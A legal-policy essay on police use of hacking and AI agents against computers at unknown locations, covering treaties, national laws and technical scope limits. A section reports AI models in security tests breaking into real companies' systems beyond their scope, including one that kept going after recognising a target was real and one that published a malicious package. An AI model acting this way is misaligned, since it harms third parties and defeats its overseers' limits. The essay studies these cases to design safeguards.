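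The law professors Kerr and Murphy reply in *Government Hacking to Light the Dark Web* that the predicted conflict has not happened. They know of no government that objected to Playpen, although the FBI's code ran on computers in many countries. Australian police hacked visitors to a child abuse site called The Love Zone, including some in the United States, and American prosecutors used the results to bring charges. In another operation, more than 70 officers from 13 countries worked together to take down over 200 such sites on Tor. Ghappour's example of a foreign backlash is the Russian charge, which involved neither Tor nor a network investigative technique.

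Under the American Law Institute's 1987 *Restatement* of foreign relations law, police may work in another state only with its consent. Kerr and Murphy argue that the rule's drafters had physical entry in mind, since all the examples they give involve officers crossing a border. The rule also depends on the police being able to ask for consent first. They can't do that when a suspect uses Tor, and they usually hack the computer to find out whose consent they need. If the rule still applied, no government could lawfully search for the suspect, even though every government might want the suspect found. The *Tallinn Manual*'s experts had also concluded that international law does not deal clearly with this situation.

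Customary international law develops from what states do in the belief that the law allows it. Kerr and Murphy infer from the record of cooperation that states now accept hacking when it is needed to find out which state to ask for consent.

This argument is persuasive for code that returns only an address, but the evidence has limits. Nearly all the examples involve child sexual abuse, which police everywhere want to stop, and Kerr and Murphy accept that governments would be much more likely to object where the conduct is not a crime in their country. A government also cannot accept a search it has never heard of, so its silence after covert hacking is weaker evidence of acceptance than its silence after an announced operation. The draft *Restatement* that the Institute was preparing in 2017 is also a difficulty for their argument, because it lists "conducting police or administrative investigations"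 as enforcement, which fits a remote search at least as well as a visit.

Kerr and Murphy also dispute that junior investigators make these decisions alone. An FBI agent testified that managers at several levels of the FBI and the Justice Department had discussed the Playpen code. This is a better response to the charge of recklessness than to Ghappour's point about foreign policy, because the offices Kerr and Murphy name belong to the FBI and the Justice Department, not the State Department.

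Daskal argues that copying data across a border does not by itself violate clearly established international law, but that governments should still limit it. Her default rule would require police to get the host state's consent before entering a device there, unless the device's location is "unknown and unknowable" or asking would endanger an important investigation. Officers would first have to take reasonable steps to find the location, and a senior official would have to approve any search without consent.

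Her second exception is much wider than Kerr and Murphy's argument, since it could cover a server whose location the police know. Foreign governments would also find it the hardest to accept, because the investigating state decides for itself that asking is too risky. The first exception is easier to defend, and it is the one that matters for a computer at a concealed location.

### What the treaties allow

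Countries can consent in advance by treaty, and the most important treaty here is the 2001 Budapest Convention on Cybercrime. The Council of Europe, a European human rights organisation, drew it up, but countries outside Europe, including the United States, have also joined. Representatives of 75 Parties attended the convention committee's November 2025 meeting, according to the Council of Europe's *Report on the 33rd Plenary of the Cybercrime Convention Committee* (2025).

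Article 32 allows police to access data abroad without the other state's permission in two cases. Under Article 32(a), they may access publicly available data, wherever it is stored. Under Article 32(b), they may access data "located in another Party" if they have the lawful and voluntary consent of someone with authority to disclose it. A typical example is an arrested suspect who agrees to let the police read a mailbox stored abroad.

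Neither case covers a hidden control server, because the gang has not opened its files to the public and will not consent. The Council of Europe's *Transborder access to data (Article 32)* (2014), a guidance note that the committee adopted, adds that Article 32(b) does not apply when the data's location is uncertain. Even a victim's consent may therefore fall outside the article if the police cannot tell which country the victim's data is in. Eurojust's *Trans-Border Access to Stored Computer Data under Article 32* (2024) gives the same reading.

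The convention does not forbid such access either. Its drafters included only the situations on which they all agreed, and stated that others are "neither authorised, nor precluded". The guidance note leaves states to judge whether a search at an unknown location is legitimate, in the light of their own law, international law and their foreign relations. The convention does not authorise police to search hidden computers, but it also does not support a claim that every such search breaches the treaty.

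The committee has tried to fill the gap since 2011, when it set up a group on cross-border access. In June 2013 it decided to begin work on a new protocol, but it put that work on hold in December. The Council of Europe's *Transborder access to data and jurisdiction* (2014) describes the obstacles. News reports about mass surveillance by intelligence agencies had made negotiations harder. The EU's data protection authorities insisted that police must follow the law of the country where the data is, which police cannot do when they do not know the country. A report in the European Parliament warned of "unfettered remote access" to computers in other jurisdictions.

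According to the same document, a growing number of states, including EU members, were giving themselves powers to reach data in foreign or unknown locations, which supports Kerr and Murphy's account of state practice. The opposition shows that states did not agree on the law, although much of that opposition concerned wider powers than finding an address. The committee later set up a group to study "extension of searches" during 2022, according to the Council of Europe's *Working group on undercover investigations and extension of searches* (2021). The states in the convention still do not appear to have agreed on a rule for loss of location.

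The Second Additional Protocol to the convention opened for signature in May 2022. ITPro's *Landmark amendments to international cyber crime treaty set to be signed* describes its provisions for faster cooperation when lives are at risk, better data sharing, and easier joint investigations. The protocol also lets police ask a company in another member state directly for a customer's identity. Once an agent has found a server's address, police could ask the hosting company who rents it, but the protocol does not authorize anyone to hack the server. It needs five ratifications to take effect, and by mid-2025 only Serbia and Japan had ratified it.

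The newest treaty is the UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted without a vote on December 24, 2024, according to Digital Watch's *Ad Hoc Committee on Cybercrime*. More than 70 states signed it in Hanoi in October 2025, but the United States did not sign there. It takes effect after 40 ratifications, which it does not appear to have reached. It helps police who hack across borders less than the Budapest Convention does, because it has no equivalent of that treaty's Article 32. Under its Article 5, the convention does not entitle a state to perform functions on another state's territory that the other state's law reserves for its own authorities.

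### Whether not knowing is an excuse

A state is generally not excused because its police did not know that a computer was abroad or did not intend their agent to enter a foreign one. The International Law Commission, the UN body that codifies international law, says that only the state's act matters, "independently of any intention", unless a particular rule requires a mental element. Haataja applies this to autonomous software and concludes that a state can violate another's sovereignty through effects it never intended. Intervention is different because it requires an intention to coerce. Under the British view, accidentally entering a foreign computer would therefore break no rule of international law.

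The International Law Commission's Articles on State Responsibility (2001) list circumstances that excuse an otherwise unlawful act. Force majeure covers an unforeseen event that makes it materially impossible for a state to comply. It does not apply here, because officers who attack a server behind Tor know that it may be abroad, and they can comply by leaving it alone. Necessity requires a grave and imminent danger to an essential interest and no other way to protect it. Stopping a cyberattack that was about to shut down hospitals might qualify, but an ordinary fraud investigation would not.

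The better defence is therefore Kerr and Murphy's argument that custom permits police to find out where a hidden computer is. That permission ends once they know the location. If an agent learns that a server is in Romania, the police know which country to ask, and the argument does not allow the agent to go on to copy the customer database. A US warrant does not impose this limit by itself, because a judge may authorize copying the address and the files in the same warrant.

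Officers would have an incentive not to look if the permission lasted until a person knew the location. Daskal's requirement that the location cannot be found through reasonable steps removes that incentive. It is stricter for an agent than for a person, because an agent can check the location before every action and it is hard to call those checks unreasonable. As with a contractor's duty to stop, the permission should end when the agent logs a Romanian address, even if no officer has read the log. No international court has decided this, but the opposite rule would reward a state for leaving its agents unsupervised.

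Some computers' locations will stay unknown after every reasonable check, for example when an agent is inside a private network whose traffic leaves through a VPN. The permission may then continue for that machine, but it should not extend automatically to the next one, whose location may be easy to find.

Removing malware is harder to justify in this way. A victim who has not hidden anything usually has an ordinary IP address, so police can look it up and ask the likely country before they act. Good intentions are also no substitute for that country's consent. Under the *Tallinn Manual*'s second test, a police force that cleans computers in another country may be doing that country's police work, even if the owners are grateful. The experts disagreed about whether a loss of function without physical damage meets the first test, and a successful clean-up may cause no loss at all. No government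 appears to have protested publicly after the Qakbot operation, in which the FBI's uninstaller reached victims around the world. Most governments would probably tolerate the removal of a known malicious program, especially after an announcement, but they may object if an agent changes other settings or breaks a machine while repairing it.

### When the agent's act is the state's act

A state is responsible only for acts that international law attributes to it. Under Article 4 of the Articles on State Responsibility, any state organ's conduct is attributed to the state, and a police force is a state organ whether it is national or local.

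Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) apply Article 4 to autonomous cyber weapons in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*. They argue that when a military cyber command uses such a weapon, attribution does not depend on "who or what executed the action". The same reasoning applies to a police force that runs an AI agent. The officers who set the agent to work are state organs, so the agent does not have to be one.

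Haataja reaches a similar result by treating autonomous software as a tool. He describes autonomy as control that people exercise in advance, when they set the software's goal and activate it. He imagines a version of Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, that learns its own way of reaching its target. If it unexpectedly damaged machines in a third country, the state that designed and activated it would still be responsible. Haataja assumes attribution in his examples, and Article 4 provides the legal basis for it.

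An agent may also exceed its officers' instructions. Article 7 attributes an organ's conduct to the state even if the organ exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions, provided that it acts in its official capacity. A state is responsible for officers who ignore a warrant, so it would be odd if it were not responsible for software that did the same. Private conduct is an exception. If an officer used the police agent to read a former partner's email, the state could argue that the officer was not acting officially.

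Contractors need a different analysis because a company is not normally a state organ. Article 8 attributes a private party's conduct to the state if the party acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice interpreted control narrowly in the 1986 *Nicaragua* case. It found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels and helped select their targets, but held that this did not make the rebels' abuses American acts. Malik and colleagues therefore warn against applying Article 8 to a state's own forces, where it would make attribution harder to prove than necessary.

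For the contractors in the White House program, the test should be easier to meet, because the government must approve and direct each operation. It is harder to apply when a contractor's agent goes outside the approved operation. According to the Commission's commentary, a state that gives lawful instructions does not normally assume the risk that a private party will carry them out unlawfully. But if the party is under the state's effective control, the state is responsible even when the party ignores particular instructions. A government that watches the agent's steps and can halt it will find it hard to deny control.

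Article 5 offers another route because it covers companies that national law empowers to exercise governmental authority. Article 7 then also applies when they exceed that authority. Searching computers with a government's authorization looks like an exercise of governmental authority, although it is uncertain whether a contract under a presidential memorandum counts as empowerment by law.

A company that hacks its attacker on its own initiative does not act for any state. Under Article 11, however, a state can make private conduct its own by acknowledging and adopting it. Police probably do not do this merely by receiving files from the company, but a minister might by announcing the break-in as a government success.

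### Telling the other state

No treaty described here requires police to tell another state that they have searched a computer on its territory. The Council of Europe's guidance note says that a searching state "may consider" notifying the other state's authorities, and that the convention neither requires nor excludes this. The Articles on State Responsibility require a state to stop a continuing breach and make reparation, but do not expressly require it to report the breach.

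The case for notification is nevertheless strong. If the police hacked a computer to learn whose consent they needed, the obvious next step is to ask for that consent. The investigation of Silk Road, a drug market on Tor, is a useful model. US investigators said a fault in the site had revealed the address of its server, which was in Iceland. Icelandic police then copied the server under their own law and gave the copy to the FBI. Security researchers doubted the FBI's account of how it found the address, but Iceland's cooperation let the FBI obtain the server's contents without an American search on Icelandic soil.

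Notification may alert a corrupt official who warns the gang, and it may amount to admitting a crime under the other country's law. These risks are stronger reasons for a government to decide carefully when and how to notify than for it never to notify. A government that stays silent also undermines the claim that other states have accepted the practice.

The state that deployed the agent, rather than its contractor or the developer, should be responsible for notifying the other state. In the United States, the officer or contractor would report the discovery to prosecutors, who can go through the Justice Department's Office of International Affairs, which handles requests for mutual legal assistance. The Budapest Convention also requires each Party to keep a contact point available at all hours. A short message could give the machine's address, the times of access, what the agent copied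 or changed, and whether it has stopped, all of which should already be in the agent's log.

In the invented case, the agent should obtain the control server's address and halt. The police unit should then ask it to copy files only if the server is in the United States or the host country agrees. If the agent has already copied files from a server that proves to be in Romania, the unit should leave them unread, tell Romania through the contact point and ask for permission to use them. For the 400 infected machines, the unit should check its database against other databases and a timing test, and pass any address that appears to be abroad to that country's police.

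## How other countries' laws treat an unknown location

Rule 41 lets a US judge issue a warrant for a computer at a concealed location, but it does not specify what officers should do if the computer turns out to be abroad. Other countries' laws address this problem differently. Dutch and Australian police may proceed until they learn where the computer is. Belgian law lets investigators copy data from abroad and report it afterwards, and Japanese law involves the foreign minister.

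None of these laws can give permission on behalf of the country where the machine is. They bind the officers of the state that passed them and protect those officers from its criminal law. They also bear on the dispute about customary international law. Kerr and Murphy had to infer from cooperation and silence that states accept hacking to find a hidden computer, and a published statute is firmer evidence because other governments can read it and object. According to Wilde and Landi, states seem to agree that hacking across borders can violate sovereignty, and also that there are often valid reasons for doing it.

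### Acting until the location is known

The Dutch government's original idea was to hack into untraceable servers that would most likely be abroad, according to *Government Hacking*, a 2013 post on the internet policy site CircleID. The bill that followed also covered other devices. The hacking power took effect on March 1, 2019, as Article 126nba of the Code of Criminal Procedure.

A prosecutor orders the hack after getting approval from an examining magistrate, a judge who supervises investigations. NL Times (2019) reported that the prosecutor must also review the plan internally. The offence must generally carry at least four years in prison and seriously disturb the legal order, and the hack must be urgently necessary for the investigation.

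Article 126nba lists what officers may do inside the computer, starting with establishing features such as the user's identity or location. Copying stored files or making data inaccessible requires an offence that carries eight years in prison or one that the government has designated by decree. The official gazette, Staatscourant (2019), explains that the decree covers computer crimes and serious ordinary crimes that people increasingly commit with computers, where the computer is often the only lead. Making data inaccessible includes deleting it while keeping a copy for the case. Dutch police therefore have express authority to do this, whereas the FBI has to defend it as a kind of seizure.

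If the prosecutor knows that the data is outside the Netherlands, the prosecutor must state this in the order, and the police normally need the other country's cooperation. If the police cannot reasonably find out where the data is, the law's explanatory memorandum and the prosecution service's guidance allow them to proceed under Dutch law, taking more care with more intrusive steps. Once they learn which country the data is in, they are to turn to its authorities before going further.

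Australia has put a similar rule in a statute, the Surveillance Devices Act 2004. Two kinds of warrant under the Act are most relevant here. A computer access warrant lets police get into a computer for evidence of an offence that generally carries at least three years in prison. A data disruption warrant lets them add, copy, delete or alter data to frustrate a crime. A judge or a member of the Administrative Review Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, can issue either.

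If it becomes apparent before a warrant is issued that officers will need data in a foreign country, the judge may authorize access to it only if an official of that country agrees. If it becomes apparent later, the warrant covers the foreign data only if such an official has agreed. Evidence that officers obtained abroad under these rules is inadmissible unless the court is satisfied that such an official agreed. The rules do not apply if everyone responsible for executing the warrant is in Australia and the location of the data "is unknown or cannot reasonably be determined".

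The word "or" makes this exception wider than the Dutch one. Read literally, it covers an officer who does not know where the data is and has not tried to find out. Daskal's test, which requires the location to be both unknown and unknowable, would exclude that officer. An Australian court might interpret the provision to require reasonable effort, although its wording does not.

The later trigger also fits an AI agent poorly, because the need for foreign data must become apparent "to the law enforcement officer primarily responsible for executing the warrant". An agent may log a foreign address hours before that officer reads the log, which raises the same question as a contractor's duty to stop. The Australian wording favours the officer, but a court could hold that the location stopped being unknown when police software recorded it.

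A third Australian power, the network activity warrant, is the closest fit for what an agent does. It lets federal police gather intelligence from computers that members of a criminal group use from time to time, even if the police cannot identify the computers, their locations or the members. An agent that found a new machine belonging to the group could therefore enter it without a new warrant. However, the information is for intelligence, and prosecutors generally cannot use it as evidence.

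### Limits on changing data

The data disruption warrant is more relevant to a clean-up of infected machines. The judge or tribunal member must find the disruption reasonably necessary and proportionate, and must consider how much it will affect lawful computer users. The warrant lasts up to 90 days. Officers may damage data only if that is reasonably necessary and proportionate, and they may not cause anyone a permanent loss of money or other property. The head of the police force must notify the Ombudsman, an independent watchdog, within seven days of the disruption, and within seven days of officers learning that they have caused material loss or damage to a lawful user.

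These conditions answer many of Edgar's objections to the FBI's botnet warrants, above all that Congress never specifically authorized them. But there is little experience of how the conditions work, because federal police obtained only five data disruption warrants between September 2021 and December 2024, according to a Parliament of Australia (2026) briefing on the 2026 bill. The Independent National Security Legislation Monitor, an official who reviews such laws, concluded that this power and the two others introduced with it in 2021 were effective and still needed.

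The Monitor also criticised how judges and tribunal members issue the warrants, including the lack of independent technical advice, according to the October 2026 update to George Criminal Lawyers' *Federal government granted unprecedented access to your online accounts* (2021). The powers were due to expire on September 4, 2026, but Parliament extended them to September 2029. The Law Council of Australia had objected to an extension before the Monitor's reforms to the issuing process were in place.

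### Copying first and telling the other state afterwards

Belgium addressed network searches earlier than most countries. Under Article 88ter of its Code of Criminal Procedure, an investigating judge who orders the search of one computer can extend it to a connected system elsewhere. The extension must be necessary to establish the truth, and either other measures must be disproportionate or evidence must be at risk of being lost. In 2016 legislators gave this power to prosecutors, but the Constitutional Court annulled the change in 2018 because it no longer required a judge. Covert hacking needs a separate order from an investigating judge.

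If the data turns out to be outside Belgium, investigators may only copy it, not delete it or block access to it. The Justice Ministry must then be told without delay, and it informs the other state if it can reasonably determine which state that is. Belgium therefore does not require consent or make the search stop at the border, and an unknown location affects only whether there is a government to notify.

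The article also limits investigators to systems to which the authorized users of the first computer specifically have access. An agent on a suspect's laptop could open the suspect's cloud folder, but it could not exploit a flaw to enter another customer's folder. Software can apply this rule more easily than it can determine which country a computer is in, because it only has to check whether it used the suspect's own login. The rule does less to protect third parties, because a saved password to an employer's server counts as the user's access even though the employer is not a suspect.

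Treating copying differently from deleting also makes sense when a machine's country is in doubt, since a government will usually object less to a copied file than to a changed system. But the Belgian rule depends on a notice reaching the other state afterwards. An agent could trigger hundreds of notices a day, and a ministry that sends each one by letter would fall behind.

### Looking at where the officer is

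British law avoids the problem by basing authority on where the police do the hacking. Under Part 5 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the head of a police force or of the National Crime Agency can issue an "equipment interference" warrant to prevent or detect serious crime. A judicial commissioner, who is a current or former senior judge, must approve the warrant, but in an urgent case can do so up to three working days after it is issued. The warrant must be necessary and proportionate, and it normally lasts six months.

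Most police forces need a connection with the British Islands to get a warrant, but it is enough that some of the authorized conduct takes place there, wherever the computer is. An officer in Manchester can therefore get a warrant for a server behind Tor without showing that it is probably in Britain. Part 5 does not expressly require the officer to stop or inform another government if the server turns out to be in Romania. This fits the British position on sovereignty in cyberspace, though the officer would still risk prosecution under Romanian law.

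A British warrant can also cover the equipment of a group with a common purpose, so police need not list every machine in advance. An agent that finds new machines could therefore work under such a warrant, but it would have no legal reason to stop. The warrant's purpose must be to obtain communications or other information, so it is not an obvious basis for deleting malware from victims' computers.

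German law does not address location either. Section 100b of the Code of Criminal Procedure has allowed covert remote searches since 2017. A panel of regional court judges must approve each search, initially for up to a month, and the suspect must be accused of an especially serious offence. In June 2025 the Federal Constitutional Court found that the section does not name every constitutional right it restricts, as formally required, but left it in force until legislators replace it.

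German law gives more guidance on what officers may do inside the computer. They may make only the changes indispensable for collecting the data. When the search ends, the software must reverse those changes automatically, as far as technically possible. Officers must also record which tool they used and when, details identifying the computer, and any lasting changes. An agent can easily keep such a record, but reversing its changes is harder if it chose its own way in and altered settings that no officer anticipated.

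### Consulting the foreign minister

Japan's parliament passed active cyber defence legislation on May 16, 2025, according to *New Legislation Signals Japan’s Shift to “Active” Cyber Defense* (2025). One of the legislation's four pillars lets the authorities access and neutralise the computers behind an attack. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy expected this power to be operational by about November 2026.

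The police power is for preventing harm, not collecting evidence. Officers designated by the head of Japan's National Police Agency may enter a system and disable the threat when immediate action is necessary to prevent serious harm. They need prior approval from an independent commission, except in emergencies, when they can notify it afterwards. If foreign systems are involved, the foreign minister must be consulted first, according to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *Active Cyber Defense Bill Clears Lower House*.

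The amended police statute appears to apply that duty whenever there is no good reason to believe that the machine is in Japan. On that reading, it treats an unknown location as foreign. The Australian exception, by contrast, removes a safeguard when the location is unknown. Japan's rule also meets part of Ghappour's objection to police hacking, because the minister responsible for foreign relations hears about the operation beforehand. However, the minister cannot ask an unidentified government for consent, and the law does not require foreign consent.

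Japan's government partly justified its law by citing Australia, Canada, Germany, Britain and the United States as countries with comparable legal frameworks, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Japan's New Cybersecurity Law Signals More Offensive Posture*. The comparison is loose, because the British warrant is for obtaining information and the US rule was written for searches. Australia's data disruption warrant is the nearest match, but once police know the machine is in another country, they normally need that country's agreement.

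The requirement that designated officers take the measures raises the same issue for an agent as the American rule that an officer be "present and acting". If the agent picks which foreign server to disable, the commission also could hardly have approved a choice that nobody had yet made.

### EncroChat

These statutes govern the state that does the hacking, while the EncroChat cases deal with the states where the hacked devices are. EncroChat sold phones with encrypted messaging, and many of its customers were criminals. French police found its servers in Roubaix, in northern France, and investigated jointly with Dutch police. In spring 2020, with a French court's authorization, they used a server to send the phones software, disguised as an update, that copied messages and other data. The operation reached 32,477 users in 122 countries, about 4,600 of them in Germany.

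Prosecutors in Frankfurt asked France for the German users' data through a European Investigation Order, the EU's form for requesting evidence from another member state. A Berlin court then asked the EU Court of Justice whether this was lawful. In April 2024 the Court held that a prosecutor could request, without a judge's approval, evidence that France already had, if German law would let a prosecutor obtain such evidence from another German case. The request did not have to meet the conditions for originally collecting the evidence.

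The Court also held, more importantly for a computer at an unknown location, that infiltrating the phones was an interception of telecommunications under Article 31 of the directive on investigation orders. A state that intercepts someone in another member state without needing that state's technical help must notify it. The police must do this before the interception if they know the person's location when they order it, and otherwise as soon as they find out. If the notified state would not have allowed the interception in a similar domestic case, it has up to 96 hours to say that the interception must stop or that the police may not use what they have collected. If the police do not know which foreign authority is competent, they can notify any suitable one.

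This is the most complete rule on the subject. It allows police to begin without knowing the location, specifies when their duty changes, and lets the other state object. But it binds only the EU states that take part in the directive, so it did not apply to phones in most of the 122 countries. Because it concerns interception, it also may not cover an agent that copies a gang's accounts from a server without accessing anyone's communications.

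The legal label also varies between cases. The English Court of Appeal held in 2021 that the same French software had taken messages while they were stored on the phones, not intercepted them in transmission, so prosecutors could use them as evidence. Britain's National Crime Agency had obtained an equipment interference warrant before the operation began. This is a useful precedent for planned operations because the state where the devices are can authorize the search under its own law even though another state's police carry it out.

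Courts have given defendants little help in challenging the foreign part of a search. The Dutch Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that Dutch judges do not review whether police working under another state's authority followed that state's law. They trust the other state's courts to do so, although the trial must still be fair. The EU Court added that a court must disregard evidence if the defendant cannot comment on it effectively and it is likely to have a preponderant influence on the findings of fact. France had kept its software secret, whereas police who use an agent might be willing to disclose everything but unable to explain why the agent opened one file and not another. A full log of the agent's commands and a copy of the exact version police ran would help.

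### Rules written for tools that do not choose

Dutch law regulates the software itself most extensively. The prosecutor's order must describe the nature and functions of the tool. The decree that implements Article 126nba requires automatic logging and, with exceptions, requires an inspection service to test a tool before police use it. A specialist team, separate from the detectives on the case, does the hacking. The Dutch justice inspectorate has reported that police often relied on commercial tools that the inspection service had not tested beforehand.

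Inspecting an agent in advance reveals less about what it will do than inspecting a fixed command does. Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026), in *When AI Agents Attack*, write that an agent that passes a test today may act less safely in another environment next month. They argue that Europe's rules fit human operators and static software, and that oversight must continue while an agent runs. They want limits on what an agent may access, logs of its actions, reports of failures, and a way to suspend an agent whose behaviour changes.

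Csernatoni and Pawlak write mainly about attackers who use AI and companies whose own agents can be hijacked, not about police warrants, but the gap they describe is wider for police. The EU's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. They regard this as a serious omission because the most consequential autonomous hacking tools may be developed in those areas. The exclusion does not cover an ordinary fraud investigation. But the Act's list of high-risk police uses, which includes assessing the reliability of evidence and the risk that someone will offend, does not mention breaking into computers. A police hacking agent may therefore be covered by the Act but not subject to most of its obligations.

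One proposal is to require political approval and a documented risk assessment for high-risk deployments. Japan's consultation with the foreign minister is a step in that direction. The proposal comes with a warning that a state's responsibility becomes harder to prove when an agent picks its own targets or goes beyond its original parameters. Notification rules have the same weakness, because they work only if somebody can establish which machines the agent entered.

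### Which model suits an agent

| Country | Who approves | While the location is unknown | Once the machine proves to be abroad | Rules on the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Prosecutor, with a magistrate's approval | Police may act if they cannot reasonably locate it | Turn to the other state | Inspection and automatic logging |
| Belgium | Investigating judge | Search may follow the user's own access | Copy only, and notify the other state | No specific rule on agents |
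| Australia | Judge or tribunal member | Police in Australia may act without foreign consent | Continue only with consent | No specific rule on agents |
| United Kingdom | Police chief, with a judicial commissioner's approval | Police may act from Britain | No express duty to stop or notify | No specific rule on agents |
| Japan | Independent commission | Apparently the same as for a foreign machine | Consult Japan's foreign minister beforehand | Designated officers must act |
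| Germany | Panel of judges | No express rule | No express rule | Limit, reverse and record changes |

The Dutch model suits an agent best, because a magistrate can approve finding the location as a purpose in its own right and consider copying or deletion later, when the police know which country the computer is in. Its weaknesses are that it relies on advance inspection and that its rule on unknown locations rests largely on guidance. The power also covers only computers that the suspect uses, so officers have a clear reason to stop an agent at a stranger's server but no authority to clean it.

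Australia has the better law on deletion, but its exception gives an unsupervised agent too much freedom. Belgium's limit on following a user's access would work well as a technical control, but its after-the-event notices would be too slow for an agent. The British warrant gives an agent the most freedom, so it depends almost entirely on the conditions that the police chief and the commissioner write into it. Japan's consultation could handle one important server, but not several hundred machines in an afternoon unless the minister approved a general plan. German law would keep an agent's changes small, but has no rule for what the agent should do at a border.

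A good statute for agents would start with the Dutch separation of purposes and add the EU's duty to notify as soon as the location is known. That duty would begin when the agent records the location, and the 96-hour period could then run while the agent waits. Wilde and Landi recommend that like-minded democracies simplify and standardize consent to police takedowns, which agents make more urgent. A country could agree in advance to a short list of acts and consider other requests individually.

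In the invented case, a Dutch unit could ask for an order limited to locating the control server and then approach the host country. An Australian unit could search the server while its location was still unknown. Neither unit could easily treat the locations of the 400 infected machines as unknown, since their IP addresses are known. Both would need American cooperation for the clean-up.

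## Building the legal limits into the agent

Officers apply a warrant's limits by reading it and using their judgement. An AI agent that moves between machines needs the same limits in a form that software can check before each step. The operator can write them into the agent's instructions and rely on the agent to follow them, or put them in separate programs that the agent cannot change. The evidence so far favours separate programs, and much of it comes from security tests that went wrong in 2026.

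### Agents that attacked real companies by mistake

In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that in six of those runs, across three incidents, a model had broken into the systems of real organisations. The tests were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a mock target and find a hidden piece of text. The prompts set no limits on where to look and told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration let them reach the internet.

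Three models were involved, and they behaved differently once there were signs that the targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 could not find the text on its mock target, but found a real company with almost the same name. In all four of its runs it recognised that the company's system was real and carried on. It took credentials and got into a database of live customer data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Its written reasoning noted that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then decided that it was in a simulation. The package ran on 15 real systems, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.
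- An unreleased research model lost contact with its target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It later concluded that the company was real and stopped.

Anthropic took some comfort from the research model's decision to stop, but in September it published a less reassuring assessment. It had found a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which brought the total to seven runs. It had also replayed the research model's run many times from the point where the model stopped, and the model stopped again within ten steps in only 5.5% of the replays. In July the company had mostly blamed the test setup. It now also blamed the models for reading evidence selectively and pursuing the task recklessly.

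These models were in an exercise, and some of them apparently believed that everything they encountered was part of it. A police agent would know that its targets were real, so the incidents do not show how it would behave. But a police agent could easily make the same mistake as Opus 4.7, which treated a system as a permitted target because the name matched and the system was reachable.

### A scope that software can read

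The scope is the written list of machines, acts and times that an authorization covers. To make it machine-readable, officers have to turn each condition in the warrant into an entry that a program can compare with what the agent is about to do. For the gang's control server in the invented case, the main entries might look like this:

| Condition in the warrant | Entry in the scope | What the software does |
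|---|---|---|
| Place to search | The server's .onion address | Blocks connections to any other address |
| Information to copy | The IP address first, listed files later | Offers only the commands for the current step |
| Deadline | 14 days after the judge signs | Closes the connection when the time runs out |
| Territory | The United States, or a country that has agreed | Halts the agent once the IP address is known |

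An .onion address keeps identifying the same server, but a home IP address can change, so its entry in the agent's scope should expire quickly. Hundreds of unrelated websites can also share one IP address, so a scope that lists only the address could let the agent into someone else's site.

Anthropic's later tests cast doubt on its suggestion in July that its models would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompts had clearly explained which systems were in scope. In simulated exercises that a model could solve only by leaving the stated scope, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. The rates in real operations could be much lower, because an automated tester was trying to provoke such actions and the models took them only when they described the situation as fake in some way. But the test rates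 are still far too high for officers to rely on instructions alone.

Something outside the agent therefore has to enforce the scope. This is usually a gateway, a separate program that passes on the agent's traffic only if the destination is on the list. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* similarly calls for "limited affordances", meaning that an agent's design should restrict what it can do.

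A gateway controls only the agent's first connection. Once the agent is inside a listed server, it can tell that server to connect to another one, and this traffic never passes through the gateway. Anthropic's research model reached the internet this way, through the machines it was supposed to attack. The operator therefore has to restrict commands as well as destinations. Limiting the agent to listing files, copying them and reporting an address, instead of giving it a full command line, prevents it from moving on to a second machine.

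An agent with so few commands will fail at some tasks that a less restricted one could do, and an exact list of machines goes out of date when a gang moves its server. Officers would then have to go back to the judge, as they would when searching without an agent.

### Checking the location before each access

The agent should check a machine's location immediately before entering it, and do the same for each machine it moves to. One check at the start is not enough, because IP addresses are reassigned and a VPN user can switch to an exit in another country within seconds. The check takes almost no time, but it can be wrong, and a judge cannot tell from an accuracy rate alone how many foreign machines the agent will enter.

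As a hypothetical example, suppose that 280 of the police unit's 400 infected machines are in the United States and 120 are abroad. A location lookup marks 90% of the domestic machines as domestic, but also wrongly marks 5% of the foreign ones as domestic. The agent then enters 258 machines, 252 domestic and 6 foreign, so about 2% of the machines it enters are abroad.

Suppose that 40 of the 120 foreign machines connect through relays in the United States, such as VPN servers or hijacked home devices. The lookup checks only the relay's address, so it clears all 40. It also clears 4 (5%) of the other 80. The agent enters 296 machines, and 44 of them, about 15%, are abroad.

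Requiring a second database to agree seems an obvious remedy. If its error rates are the same and its errors are independent of those of the first, the results are as follows:

| Check | Domestic machines cleared | Foreign machines cleared | Share abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lookup, no relays | 252 | 6 | 2% |
| One lookup, 40 machines behind relays | 252 | 44 | 15% |
| Two lookups, no relays | 227 | 0 | 0% |
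| Two lookups, 40 machines behind relays | 227 | 40 | 15% |

The second database removes the ordinary errors, but it does nothing about relays because both lookups use the same misleading address. It also leaves the malware on the computers of another 25 American victims.

Comparing response times might also catch some of the relays. If an IP address replies to a simple connection request in 10 milliseconds but the malware behind it takes 200, the malware may be running on a machine much further away. A slow computer can cause the same delay, so this test can only raise doubt about where the machine is.

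The result also depends on what share of the machines are abroad. If 280 of the 400 were abroad and only 120 in the United States, the first lookup would clear 108 domestic and 14 foreign machines, and 11% of the machines the agent entered would be abroad even without relays. An officer who applies for a warrant should therefore tell the judge how many foreign machines the agent will probably enter and what that estimate assumes about relays.

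### Separate permission for probing, access and modification

The agent should need separate permission for each kind of act, and should not have the tools for that act until it has permission. For the control server, officers could first allow only probing, which may reveal the address without a break-in. They might then allow the agent to copy files, and would have to decide separately whether it may delete anything.

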